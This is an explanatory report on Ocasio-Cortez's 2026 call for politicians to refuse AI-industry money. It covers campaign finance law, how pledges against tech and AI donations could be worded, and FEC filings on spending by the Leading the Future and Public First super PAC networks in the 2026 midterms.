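# Ocasio-Cortez's call for politicians to refuse AI money

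## What Ocasio-Cortez asked for, and how money reaches American campaigns

Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives from New York and one of the best-known politicians on the left of her party. On March 26, 2026, she called on politicians to refuse campaign money from the artificial intelligence industry. The midterm elections, in which Americans choose the whole House and about a third of the Senate, were seven months away. People and companies in the industry had already begun funding their own political groups, including Leading the Future, which wants light regulation set only by the federal government, and Public First, which wants stricter rules.

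She made the call in four sentences on X. "Politicians - especially Dems - should pledge not to take AI money," she wrote, as reproduced by Latin Times (2026). She said the industry was "buying up influence ahead of the midterms" and that Democrats who accepted its money would "lose authority and trust as the public bears the cost". She ended, "Their money will end up being toxic anyway. People are catching on." She did not say what counts as AI money, but the natural reading is campaign money from AI companies, their executives and investors, and groups they fund.

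### The moratorium bill

The post came one day after Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, appeared at the Capitol to announce a bill against data centers, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI models. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders' office, says the bill would immediately halt data center development until national safeguards existed. Those safeguards would have to ensure that AI products are safe, that workers share in the economic gains, and that data centers do not raise utility prices or damage communities and the environment. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without comparable protections. *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, an Associated Press report published by PBS News, described the bill as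 unlikely to advance in either chamber.

The House had no bill of its own in March. Ocasio-Cortez introduced one on June 24 with nine Democratic cosponsors, according to the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where she sits, and the Foreign Affairs Committee, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) reports that the bill covers any facility used for large-scale AI development or drawing more than 20 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 16,000 American homes. To lift the moratorium, Congress would have to set up government review of AI products before release and guarantee that new data centers go ahead only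 with community approval and without public subsidies. Broadband Breakfast considered this version, too, unlikely to pass.

Two Democratic senators attacked the bill the week it was announced. John Fetterman of Pennsylvania wrote that a "moratorium is China First", meaning that it would hand the lead in AI to China, and Mark Warner of Virginia called the idea "idiocy" for much the same reason. Neither was talking about campaign money, though Fox News' *Sen Bernie Sanders and Rep Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez push proposal ...* (2026) covered both Fetterman's remark and the call for a pledge. A politician could accept or refuse an AI executive's donation regardless of their position on the data center moratorium.

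### The claims in the post

Ocasio-Cortez made five claims in the post, and they need different kinds of evidence. Her claim that the industry is buying influence means both that it spends heavily on elections and that the spending changes what politicians do. Public filings can confirm the spending, but not whether a vote in Congress would have gone the other way without it.

The claim that Democrats who take the money will lose authority and trust is a prediction about how other people will treat them. Pollsters can ask voters how they would react to such a donation, though people may vote differently from what they tell a pollster. Ocasio-Cortez went further by calling the money "toxic". If she is right, a candidate is worse off with the money than without it, and even a candidate with no ethical objection should turn it down. That is a strong claim, because the advertising that campaign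 money buys may well win more votes than the source of the money loses. "People are catching on" describes a trend, and confirming it requires measurements from at least two different times.

Ocasio-Cortez did not explain in the post her claim that the public bears the cost, but her other statements make it fairly plain that she meant the power, water and public money that data centers take from everyone else. At the press conference on March 25, she said that AI companies should provide their own energy and stop trying to "free ride off of the American people". In her written statement that day, she said data center construction was helping to "inflate electric bills in communities across the country".

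On electricity bills, the evidence supports her for some regions but not for the country as a whole. The strongest evidence for her view comes from PJM, the grid operator for Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants for being available in a future year, and households cover much of the price through their bills. In 2025 its independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, calculated that existing and forecast data centers had added about $9.3 billion to the auction for the year beginning in June 2025. But when researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle compared all the states that same year, they found that inflation-adjusted prices tended to fall between 2019 and 2024 in the states where demand grew fastest, because utilities there could spread the grid's fixed costs over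 more sales. Both findings can be right, since new demand can lower bills where the grid has spare capacity and raise them where utilities must build plants and lines. Where they must build, the effect on households depends largely on whether regulators charge the data centers or all customers. The state comparison also stops in 2024, before much of the present building boom, so it may understate how much data centers raise prices now.

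Her evidence on water is weaker. Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* reports that at a congressional hearing in the spring, she held up jars of brown water from Morgan County, Georgia, where Meta has built a data center, and said Congress should investigate how such sites affect water quality. The jars are good evidence that someone's water was dirty, but they don't establish that the data center caused it. An investigation would presumably try to determine the cause.

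Ocasio-Cortez has worried about public money since at least November 2025, when Common Dreams reported her telling a House subcommittee that "we should not be entertaining a bailout" if the AI investment bubble pops. A bailout is a cost the public might bear one day, unlike a power bill that has already arrived. West (2026) made the broadest version of the complaint in written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June, saying that Americans absorb all of AI's downside risks, including higher prices and lost jobs. This is an argument about who carries risk, not a measurement of anyone's losses.

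### What she said afterwards

In the months after the post, Ocasio-Cortez spoke mostly about data centers and the industry's finances, and less about donations. On July 21, soon after New York State adopted a one-year moratorium on the largest data centers, she addressed the issue during an Energy and Commerce Committee debate on legislation. Responding to suggestions that places unwilling to host data centers should perhaps go without the computing power, she said the same could be said of Silicon Valley, and asked any colleague who wanted to live beside a data center to raise a hand (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026, *If Anyone Wants to Live Right Next to One of These Data Centers*).

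By August reporters were treating her as a possible presidential candidate for 2028. For *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic candidates whether they agreed with Sanders that AI companies should stop building machines that humans cannot control. Her chief of staff, Mike Casca, noted that she was leading the moratorium bill in the House but declined to comment on halting the technology itself. Of those Democrats, only she and Ro Khanna, a California congressman, had expressed any support for a pause on data centers.

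In September she drew the distinction more sharply. The Norwegian newspaper Klassekampen reported on September 21 that she regards the fear of evil AI robots as a distraction from the industry's dangerous financial speculation and corruption. *Langer ut mot KI-gambling* (Grasaas-Stavenes, 2026) reports that she warned against tech oligarchs' doomsday story and said the oligarchs would let ordinary people pay if the AI bubble burst. Her mention of corruption is closest to her March post, and the rest repeats the point about who bears the cost.

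This differs considerably from the language she and Sanders used when they launched their bill. In March, Sanders's office spoke of threats to "the future of humanity" and of a race to build an AI that destroys the planet. When her own office described the House version in June, the corresponding passage referred to "long-term economic and social stability" and omitted the line about destroying the planet. A commentary in The Nation (2026) had argued in July that the two allies view the technology differently, with Sanders responding to the industry's own exaggerated account of its products and Ocasio-Cortez focusing on the harm people already feel. The change in wording fits that reading, though not perfectly, because in both March and June she also spoke of "the existential harm AI poses to our society". The case for refusing AI money does not depend on how powerful AI becomes, because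 a donor can buy influence even for a product that disappoints.

### How money enters a federal race

Ocasio-Cortez called for a pledge but did not draft one, define AI money, publish a list of signers, or name a penalty for politicians who broke the pledge. Justin Pearson, a Tennessee state legislator running for Congress, answered "Yes!!!!!!!!" within the day, but her post did not specify which donations to return. Working that out requires knowing how money reaches American campaigns. American law limits what donors may give to a candidate but mostly does not limit spending, unlike the law in countries that cap what a party or candidate may spend.

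The simplest route is a direct contribution, a gift from a person to a candidate's own campaign. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers the rules, adjusts the limit on these gifts for inflation every odd-numbered year. For the 2026 races, each person could give a candidate $3,500 per election, up from $3,300. *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025), a summary by the law firm Covington, explains that the primary, in which a party picks its nominee, and the general election count separately, so one donor could give a candidate $7,000 in all. The campaign must report the name and employer of anyone who gives more than $200, and it can refuse or return a gift.

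Congress banned corporate gifts to federal candidates in 1907, and the ban still stands, so no candidate for the House or Senate can lawfully accept a check from the treasury of OpenAI or Google. A company can instead set up a corporate PAC, or political action committee. The company pays the committee's running costs, and the committee collects up to $5,000 a year from each staff member or shareholder who gives and passes the money on to candidates. An established PAC that supports several candidates could give each of them $5,000 per election in 2025-2026, according to Akin Gump's *FEC Issues New Federal Political Contribution Limits for 2025-2026 Election Cycle* (2025). American politicians who promise to take no corporate money usually mean money from these PACs. They can still accept a personal check for $7,000 from a company's chief executive without breaking that promise.

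In this period, an individual could also give up to $44,300 a year to the main account of a national party committee. The party could then spend it on behalf of candidates who had pledged to refuse that donor's money.

All these sums are small compared with what donors may spend outside the campaigns. In January 2010 the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United v. FEC* that the government may not limit corporations' independent expenditures, meaning spending for or against a candidate that is not coordinated with any candidate. The Court reasoned that such spending does not corrupt because the candidate has no part in it. Two months later, a federal appeals court applied that reasoning in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* and ruled that donors may give without limit to groups that make only independent expenditures. These groups, called super PACs, may take money from companies as well as people but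 may not give any of it to candidates. An investor who has given a candidate the legal maximum of $7,000 can also give a super PAC $7 million, and the super PAC can spend all of it on advertisements for the same candidate.

A super PAC must disclose its donors to the FEC, but donors can conceal their identity by giving through a nonprofit or a newly formed company. Many nonprofits may spend on elections so long as politics is not their main purpose, and they generally do not have to name the people who fund them. A nonprofit can buy advertisements itself or give to a super PAC, which then accurately lists the nonprofit as its donor without revealing where the money came from. Americans call this dark money. It complicates a pledge to refuse AI money because a candidate may benefit from such money without being able to know its source.

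Ocasio-Cortez asked politicians not to "take" the industry's money. A candidate who takes a direct contribution or a PAC check can return it. With an independent expenditure, a super PAC buys the advertisements itself, so the candidate never receives any money to return. She may learn of the advertisements only when voters do, and the law forbids her to coordinate the spending with the group. She can say publicly that she does not want the help, but the group can still run the advertisements.

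## What a pledge against AI money would have to say

The nearest existing model for a pledge to refuse AI money is the No Big Tech Money pledge. A bipartisan group launched it to press candidates in the 2024 elections, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Group Pressures 2024 Presidential Candidates to Turn Down Big Tech*. The one-sentence pledge on the group's website commits signers to refuse contributions from "Big Tech executives, lobbyists, and PACs". No Big Tech Money's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains what that means for a campaign.

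### The No Big Tech Money pledge

A campaign that signs the pledge must refuse any contribution over $200 from a covered company's corporate PAC, named executives or registered lobbyists. Federal campaigns must disclose donors above that amount, so anyone can search the public filings for a breach.

"Named executives" is a securities law term that usually means a company's chief executive, its chief financial officer and its three other highest-paid executives, whom the company lists each year in its annual report or proxy statement. The clause covers five companies, so it applies to roughly 25 people at a time. The clause on lobbyists covers many more, because it includes all federal and state lobbyists who work for one of the five companies or have one as a client.

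Everyone else at these companies may donate. The group reasons that gifts from rank-and-file workers "do not send the same political signal" as gifts from executives and lobbyists. The exemption depends on the donor's job, not the amount, so a Google engineer could give a signer the full $7,000. That seems sensible at a company with more than 100,000 employees, but less obviously so at an AI startup, where an early engineer may own stock worth millions.

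The pledge takes effect on signing, so a candidate who accepted a check from a Meta executive the day before could keep the money. The group treats the pledge as a lifetime commitment that also applies to the signer's later campaigns, including those for other offices. A campaign that receives a prohibited gift should preferably return it, but may instead give the same amount to an organization that fights tech monopolies and is not part of the coalition behind the pledge.

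No Big Tech Money enforces its pledge lightly. It admits that it cannot actively monitor contributions, so it investigates only when someone reports a possible violation. If it confirms one, the candidate has a week to return the money. The only penalty for refusing is removal from the list of signers. The group does not seem to keep its website current either, since the home page still has an invitation for visitors to write to their "2024 congressional candidates".

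### Who counts as the AI industry

Most of these clauses could go into a pledge against AI money with little change, but the list of companies would have to change. It names Alphabet, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), that firm and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, supplied all of the $25 million that Leading the Future raised in the first quarter of 2026. A candidate who signed the No Big Tech Money pledge could accept $7,000 from each founder without breaking it.

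The group identified the five companies using the definition of "covered platform" in the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a 2021 antitrust bill about large online platforms. In the group's summary, a platform qualifies if it has at least 50 million monthly users or 100,000 business users, a market value or US sales above $550 billion, and a critical role for the businesses that trade on it. Using a bill's definition avoids arguments over which companies belong, but Congress never passed this bill, and LegiScan's *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* lists it as dead.

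Senators introduced a new version of the bill with different thresholds on June 11, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *American Innovation and Choice Online Act was introduced to Senate*. Grassley and Klobuchar explain in *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA)* that it covers only platforms with at least $175 billion in average annual revenue that also reach 34% of American subscriber households or of monthly users over the age of 12. Updating the pledge to match would not solve the problem with AI money, because a venture capital firm runs no platform and would not be covered however low Congress set the thresholds.

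Campaigners against oil money define the fossil fuel industry by what a company mainly does. Under the pledge in No Fossil Fuel Money's *Submission Form*, candidates refuse gifts of more than $200 from the PACs, lobbyists and executives of companies "whose primary business" is extracting, processing, distributing or selling oil, gas or coal. This test works well for ExxonMobil, but applied to AI it would produce almost the reverse of the Big Tech list. It would cover OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main business is AI, but not Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft, whose main businesses are advertising, retail, software and cloud computing. It would again miss Andreessen Horowitz, whose primary business is investing.

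A narrow list can also favor the companies left off it. A few years ago, some Republicans in Congress swore off donations from five tech companies. *Why Republicans are swearing off taking Big Tech money*, from NetChoice, a trade group that represents Amazon and Google, quotes the group's Carl Szabo objecting that "only their competitors" would now be able to influence those Republicans. Szabo was defending his members, but he had a point, and it applies to AI too. A politician who refused OpenAI's money and took Google's would have changed which AI company could influence her.

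A very broad definition of AI money would rule out donations from much of corporate America, because chipmakers, electric utilities and construction firms all profit from the AI boom, and most large companies now use the technology. Few candidates in close races would sign such a pledge.

### Five donations under two pledges

The wording below tries to avoid both problems. It is an illustration written for comparison, and no campaign uses it.

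> I will not accept more than $200 from the PAC, executives, directors or registered lobbyists of any company that develops general-purpose AI models, or from the partners of any investment firm with more than $100 million in such companies. I will return any such gift within a week. If a group advertises for me or against my opponent, and more than a tenth of its money comes from these companies, firms or people, I will publicly denounce the advertising within three days, whatever the group's position on AI.

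The table shows what a signer of each pledge would have to do with five kinds of support.

| Support | No Big Tech Money | Illustrative pledge |
|---|---|---|
| $150 from an AI engineer | Keep it | Keep it |
| $7,000, the legal maximum, from an OpenAI executive | Keep it | Return it |
| $5,000 from Microsoft's PAC | Return it | Return it |
| $1 million of advertising by a super PAC that AI investors fund | Nothing | Denounce it |
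| $1 million of advertising by a group that wants stricter AI rules | Nothing | Denounce it if AI companies or investors supply over a tenth of the group's money |

The best reason to write a new pledge is the OpenAI executive's $7,000, since the engineer's $150 is an easy case under any sensible wording. Extending the pledge to private companies takes care. A venture capital partnership, for example, publishes no list of named executives, so the illustrative pledge refers to partners and directors instead. That wording would still miss someone like Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir and a backer of Leading the Future, if he gave as a private individual and held no post at a covered company or firm.

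Money from a corporate PAC can also reach a signer indirectly. Many members of Congress run leadership PACs, which they use to support their party's other candidates. Kalra (2026), in *How Corporate PAC Money Gets to Democrats Who Swore It Off*, reports that many Democratic leadership PACs take significant sums from corporate PACs and then give to candidates in competitive districts, including some who have sworn off corporate PAC money. Neither pledge in the table would stop Microsoft's $5,000 from arriving this way. To avoid this money, a signer would have to question her own party leaders about their donors or turn down their help.

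### Advertising that a candidate cannot refuse

The $1 million of super PAC advertising is hard for a pledge to cover because the candidate never receives the money. It is worth more than 140 times the largest gift an individual can make to her.

A candidate cannot negotiate with a super PAC over its advertisements either. Under the federal rules described in the FEC's *Coordinated communications*, an advertisement is coordinated if someone makes it in cooperation or consultation with a candidate, or at her "request or suggestion". The regulation, the eCFR's *What is a “coordinated communication”?*, sets a three-part test: someone other than the candidate or a party must pay for the advertisement, its content must meet one standard, and the conduct between the two sides must meet another. An advertisement that meets all three parts generally counts as an in-kind contribution, a gift of something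 other than cash, and a super PAC may not make such contributions.

The remaining option is for the candidate to disavow the super PAC's spending. Her public objection does not appear to count as coordination, because the rule concerns advertisements made at her request. But if the super PAC continues anyway, she may benefit from both its spending and the credit for objecting to it.

Some candidates would rather not object to a super PAC's support. In Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future*, a representative of Val Hoyle's campaign argued that "There's no finances to necessarily reject here". He said the campaign had received no money from the super PAC and knew of no spending on Hoyle's behalf. Any candidate could say they had received no money, because super PACs cannot legally contribute to candidates, but the claim about spending is hard to reconcile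 with the $292,419 in spending that Transformer cited from public disclosures.

A pledge could, however, forbid candidates from filling out questionnaires like the one Hoyle completed for Build American AI, a dark money group that Leading the Future funds. Her campaign told Transformer that the endorsement came after she filled it out. A candidate cannot turn down an advertisement, but she can decline an endorsement. She can also promise not to engage in "redboxing", the practice of posting on a campaign website the messages that a friendly super PAC should use. These promises would be easier to keep and to check than a promise to refuse the advertising.

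In November 2026, the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the party's presidential debates, adopted a penalty for candidates who fail to disavow outside advertising. To debate in the 2028 primaries, candidates must sign a pledge to denounce advertising by super PACs and dark money nonprofits. *DNC Ties 2028 Debate Stage to a Pledge Against Dark Money* (Moore, 2026) explains the procedure. A campaign reports an advertisement to the DNC. If the DNC agrees that the ad breaks the rules, the candidate it promotes must denounce the spending. If the ad attacks a candidate, all of that candidate's Democratic rivals must denounce it. Anyone who misses the deadline cannot debate until they comply, and the DNC posts complaints and denunciations on a public tracker.

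The clause on attacks matters for AI money because some of the industry's largest efforts have opposed candidates. Good Morning America reported that, by March 16, a super PAC tied to Leading the Future had spent more than $2.2 million opposing Alex Bores, a supporter of AI regulation running in a Democratic House primary in New York. A pledge covering only supportive advertising would have required nothing of his opponents, even though they stood to gain from that spending.

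The DNC's pledge still has large gaps. It does not apply to House or Senate primaries or to the general election, and it does not cover canvassing or text messages. A candidate has to denounce each group only once, however long the group keeps spending. Moore also notes that the pledge leaves out advertising by trade associations, limited liability companies and corporations. After *Citizens United*, an AI company could therefore buy advertisements in its own name, and the candidate they helped could take part in debates without denouncing them.

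Few people involved expect the DNC's pledge to stop the spending. Experts question both its enforcement and its effectiveness (Schneid, 2026, *To Debate in 2028, Democrats Will Have to Disavow Dark Money*). The DNC's chair, Ken Martin, called it an "imperfect step forward" (Quarshie, 2026, *DNC's 2028 dark money crackdown has a problem*). A Democratic operative who has worked on presidential super PACs predicted some new hurdles for them but saw "not a chance" of the pledge taking them out of the primary altogether (Greenwood, 2026, *What the DNC's 'Fair Campaign Practices' Pledge Means for Super PACs*).

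Rob Flaherty, the deputy manager of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, raised objections that any AI pledge would also face. Outside groups could attack a signer and outspend them. Rich candidates who fund their own campaigns would gain an advantage. A nominee who had denounced a friendly super PAC in the primary might have to take it back when she needed its help in the general election. An AI pledge could ease the last problem by covering both the primary and the general election, but Democrats would then have to denounce help against Republicans who had promised nothing.

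A pledge could instead denounce outside money in general. Catch Fire Movement's *Candidates who signed the People's Pledge* lists four Democrats who promised to oppose independent expenditures by "wealthy, corporate, and dark money groups" in their primaries and challenged their opponents to do the same. One of them is Brad Lander, a House candidate in New York. The pledge shares its name with a 2012 agreement between two Senate candidates. A candidate who signs it does not need to know whether a group's money comes from AI, which helps when the donors are secret. Under the illustrative pledge, nobody could work out whether a dark money group got a tenth of its funds from the industry.

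### The 2026 pledge against Leading the Future

Campaigners wrote a pledge against AI money in 2026 and avoided the problem of defining the term by naming a single network. Bleeding the Future, which the organizers of a ChatGPT boycott run with a coalition of more than 50 groups, asks politicians to "REJECT Leading the Future". Its signers include Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Representatives Greg Casar of Texas and Pat Ryan of New York. The campaign gave its sign-up form a much broader title, Action Network's *No AI money in politics*, but uses it to demand that politicians reject all funding from Leading the Future and publicly condemn the network's efforts to undermine AI laws. Demand Progress' *AI Money Watch Tracks Big Tech Super PAC Leading the Future’s Efforts* announced a website with a similarly broad name that also follows only this network.

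Naming one opponent makes the pledge simple. A candidate needs no thresholds or list of executives, and voters can easily remember what she promised. The organizers say they chose Leading the Future because it is the largest AI super PAC and, in their view, the worst.

Candidates never receive money from Leading the Future, so the demand to reject its funding would change little, and the demand to condemn it matters more. Taken literally, neither demand covers a $7,000 personal check from OpenAI's president or $5,000 from Microsoft's PAC. Markey read the promise more broadly and said that Congress must refuse "every penny" from the network and from the "MAGA tech oligarchs who fund it", which would include their personal checks. A pledge of this kind should also name affiliates. Axios reports that Leading the Future passed $5 million each to American Mission PAC and Think Big PAC in the first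 quarter of 2026. A candidate those PACs supported might truthfully say that Leading the Future itself had bought no advertisements for her.

### Money for stricter rules

The most contentious question a pledge would have to settle is whether money from super PACs that favor stricter AI regulation counts as AI money. Former members of Congress Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, created such super PACs to counter the industry's, according to Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*. Bleeding the Future does not ask politicians to reject Public First, the network on this side whose backers include Anthropic.

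One view is that any money from an AI company counts as AI money, whatever its purpose. Anthropic sells AI models, and Congress will write the rules it must follow. A company can favor strict rules out of conviction and still gain from them, for instance if complying would cost its rivals more. A politician who owes her seat to such a company may also find it hard to oppose the company on other issues, such as copyright or data centers.

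The two sides also use similar methods. The Texas Tribune (2026) counts Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC, both of which want stricter rules, among the AI-linked groups whose generic names obscure their ties to the industry. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that a super PAC on the same side, which spent heavily to support Bores, received nearly $10 million in one quarter from the nonprofit Public First Action. Voters of Tomorrow, a youth group that endorsed Bleeding the Future, warned of elections becoming "proxy wars between AI companies", which implies companies on both sides.

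The opposing view is that a pledge should exempt donors who want stricter AI regulation. Ocasio-Cortez objected to an industry buying influence while the public bears the cost. A donor who pays to elect people who will regulate AI more strictly is not buying permission to pass costs on to the public, and may well be trying to prevent that. Axios also found that groups focused on AI safety had raised far less than the industry. If candidates who want strict rules disavow all AI money and their opponents disavow none, the pledge will widen that gap.

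Some of the money for stricter rules does not come from companies. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by tech workers, reported having just under $400,000 in July. No Big Tech Money exempts rank-and-file staff, so by its reasoning this is not the industry's money. These groups still want influence. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October a group called Guardrails Action warned politicians they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulations. Unions and environmental groups regularly make such threats, and a pledge against one industry's money is not meant to stop them.

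The political scientist David Primo would question the need for a pledge against either network. He told Good Morning America that AI groups were spending openly to persuade voters, not to bribe anyone, and that this "might actually be democracy functioning really well". He is right that an advertisement is not a bribe, but a candidate can still feel indebted for one, and nonprofits on both sides do not have to name their donors.

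The source of the money is a better test for a pledge than its aim. Ocasio-Cortez made no exception for good causes, and an exception would require someone to judge motives. Leading the Future also says it serves the public, and its spokesman accused Bores of threatening American innovation and job creation. The source is easier to establish than the motive, because campaign filings can often show who paid. This test would permit support from Guardrails Alliance as long as the group's money came from ordinary workers, and would treat Anthropic the same as OpenAI. It would be hardest on candidates who want strict AI rules, because they would have to denounce their own allies while opponents who hadn't signed kept theirs.

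## What the campaign-finance filings show

AI companies, their executives and their investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections, as Ocasio-Cortez said in March they were doing. By November 11, eight days after the vote, the two main super PAC networks had spent $62.8 million for or against candidates for Congress, with $36.0 million from Leading the Future and $26.8 million from Public First, according to the FEC data in PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*.

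The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) puts fundraising for the 2026 elections at more than $16 billion, so the two networks' spending came to only about 0.4% of the total. But the networks concentrated on a few dozen races, mostly primaries, where a few hundred thousand dollars can dominate the advertising. In one Texas House primary, an affiliate of Leading the Future paid for nearly half of all advertising on behalf of the Republican Chris Gober, The Texas Tribune reported.

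### Leading the Future

The super PAC Leading the Future raises money and gives it to affiliates. By November 11, it had bought no ads for or against candidates in its own name. Its affiliate Think Big, which works in Democratic races, had spent $19.7 million, and American Mission, which works in Republican races, had spent $16.3 million. The network also includes the nonprofit Build American AI. *Networks*, part of technology writer Molly White's site Tech Influence Watch, traces this design to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, is also Fairshake's spokesman.

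The network has announced much more money than it has reported to the FEC. It said it raised $125 million in 2025, but Sludge (2026) found a little over $50 million in its super PACs' filings for that year. In April 2026 it claimed more than $140 million for the whole network. By then its lead super PAC had reported $50.1 million for 2025, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026), and $25 million for the first quarter of 2026, for a total of $75.1 million.

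Gifts to Build American AI probably explain much of the difference. The nonprofit had about $50 million in the bank before the election, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*. The network may also have counted promised gifts. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, planned a second gift of $25 million and then withdrew it.

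The money received came from very few people. Brockman and his wife Anna had given $12.5 million each by early April, and Sludge lists $12.5 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Smaller donors include Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity.

Fundraising by the lead super PAC then slowed sharply. It began the second quarter with about $51 million, transferred $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission, and ended June with $31.5 million, according to Axios. It must therefore have raised very little that quarter.

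### Public First and Anthropic's gifts

Public First's money is harder to trace because more of it passes through a nonprofit, Public First Action. Three super PACs work alongside it. Jobs and Democracy PAC, which backs Democrats, had spent $18.9 million by November 11, and Defending Our Values PAC, which backs Republicans, had spent $7.9 million. Public First PAC mainly passes money to the other two.

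Public First Action had raised around $50 million by April 2, its spokesperson told Kofsky for *The AI industry is all in for the 2026 midterms* (2026). By June 30 it claimed to have raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its organizers credited a backlash against the industry's attacks on candidates who favor regulation. The group does not publish its donors, though its leader, Brad Carson, has said they include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X.

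In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, saying that the government was doing too little to regulate AI. A spokesman said in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) that the group may use the money only to educate the public about AI policy. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) also reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. The company may have given again in the summer, since Sledge cites a July 22 Reuters report of a $20 million Anthropic donation to a group that supports AI regulation.

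The restriction keeps Anthropic's money out of campaign advertising, but that money probably still helps the network's candidates. If Anthropic pays for public education, Public First Action can put more of its other donors' money into elections, as it did when it funded Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter. Any politician who benefited would also know that Anthropic was the network's most prominent supporter.

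Anthropic's executives and staff can give to the super PACs without any such restriction. They gave much of the about $3.4 million that Public First PAC raised in the second quarter, including $1 million from the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The PAC passed $3.3 million on to Jobs and Democracy PAC.

### One primary, then safe seats

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, by Sledge's count, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law as a state legislator. PaidForPolitics lists slightly more spending for or against him, with $15.0 million in support from Public First's side and $8.2 million in opposition from Leading the Future's.

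Bores therefore lost despite having almost twice as much AI money behind him as against him. By the end of the campaign, the industry was not outspending a lone critic, though that description fitted better earlier on. In mid-April, Axios put Jobs and Democracy PAC's support for him at nearly $470,000, about a fifth of what Leading the Future's affiliate had spent against him a month before. Much of the money for Bores was a response to the attacks on him.

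Both networks spent far less after the primaries. By late October they had put $8.5 million into the general election, compared with $29.4 million in the primaries, not counting money spent on Bores. Sledge checked the spending against independent race ratings and found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending, roughly $3 million, had gone to contested general election races. Much of the rest of their general election money supported candidates in safe seats.

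The last-minute burst of spending that Sledge thought possible does not seem to have happened. The PaidForPolitics total for November 11 is only about $3.6 million above the late-October figures, and part of that gap may come from differences in counting.

The campaign-finance and industry observers Sledge interviewed think the groups had realized how unpopular AI was. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen said the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". He may be right, but Leading the Future had another reason to avoid contested races, and the filings fit either explanation. Contested races decide which party controls Congress, so helping either party win one would anger the other party's leaders. The group told Curi that AI legislation would need 60 votes in the Senate, which means votes from both parties. A donor can also influence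 who holds a safe seat by spending less money in the primary, when fewer people vote.

### Meta and the state elections

Federal filings don't show most of Meta's election money because the company has concentrated on the states. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, citing the New York Times, reports that Meta set aside $65 million to elect AI-friendly state officials in 2026. That is not far below what Leading the Future's main super PAC had reported raising by the end of March. The spending that has been traced is much smaller. In Texas, a Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on state primaries, including races for comptroller and the legislature.

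Leading the Future also sent $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state-level committee, in the first quarter of 2026. Nobody has a reliable national total for state-level spending of this kind because each state runs its own disclosure system. White leaves state races out of Tech Influence Watch because she can't reconcile all 50 systems.

### Gifts to candidates and parties

Direct contributions were much smaller than advertising spending. By mid-November the PACs of AI and tech companies had given $2.4 million to campaigns, about a fifteenth of what Leading the Future's affiliates spent. Google's PAC gave $893,000, Amazon's $859,000 and Microsoft's $587,000. AnthroPAC, a newer PAC funded by Anthropic's employees, gave $62,000.

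Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations, totaling more than $880,000, from Anthropic employees through the end of March. The median gift was $3,500, the legal maximum for one election. OpenAI employees had given more than $300,000. Anthropic employees gave the most to Bores, who received $186,000, and Scott Wiener, who received more than $110,000. Wiener, a House candidate in San Francisco, had led the effort to pass California's AI safety law.

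Many donors at OpenAI backed the opposite side from their company's president. Mission Local reports that 16 employees gave Bores a combined $86,000 directly and two gave $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance, which supported him. Another employee gave $200,000 to a separate pro-Bores super PAC. A pledge to refuse gifts from AI companies' staff would have cost Bores and Wiener far more than it would have cost most of the industry's favored candidates.

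Ocasio-Cortez directed her call "especially" at Democrats. By November 11, the two networks had spent roughly $30 million on ads supporting Democrats and $24 million on ads supporting Republicans. Half of the Democratic total was for Bores. Leading the Future alone spent more to support Republicans ($16.3 million) than Democrats (about $11.5 million), and all of its negative spending was against Bores.

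Gifts to the parties leaned much more heavily Republican. Tech Influence Watch's *Beneficiaries* lists about $13.3 million from AI donors to the Republican Party's main committees and allied super PACs, and about $3.6 million to their Democratic counterparts. It also lists $42 million for Donald Trump, who was not on the ballot. More than half of that probably came from the Brockmans, who gave $25 million to the pro-Trump super PAC MAGA Inc., according to Bloomberg Government.

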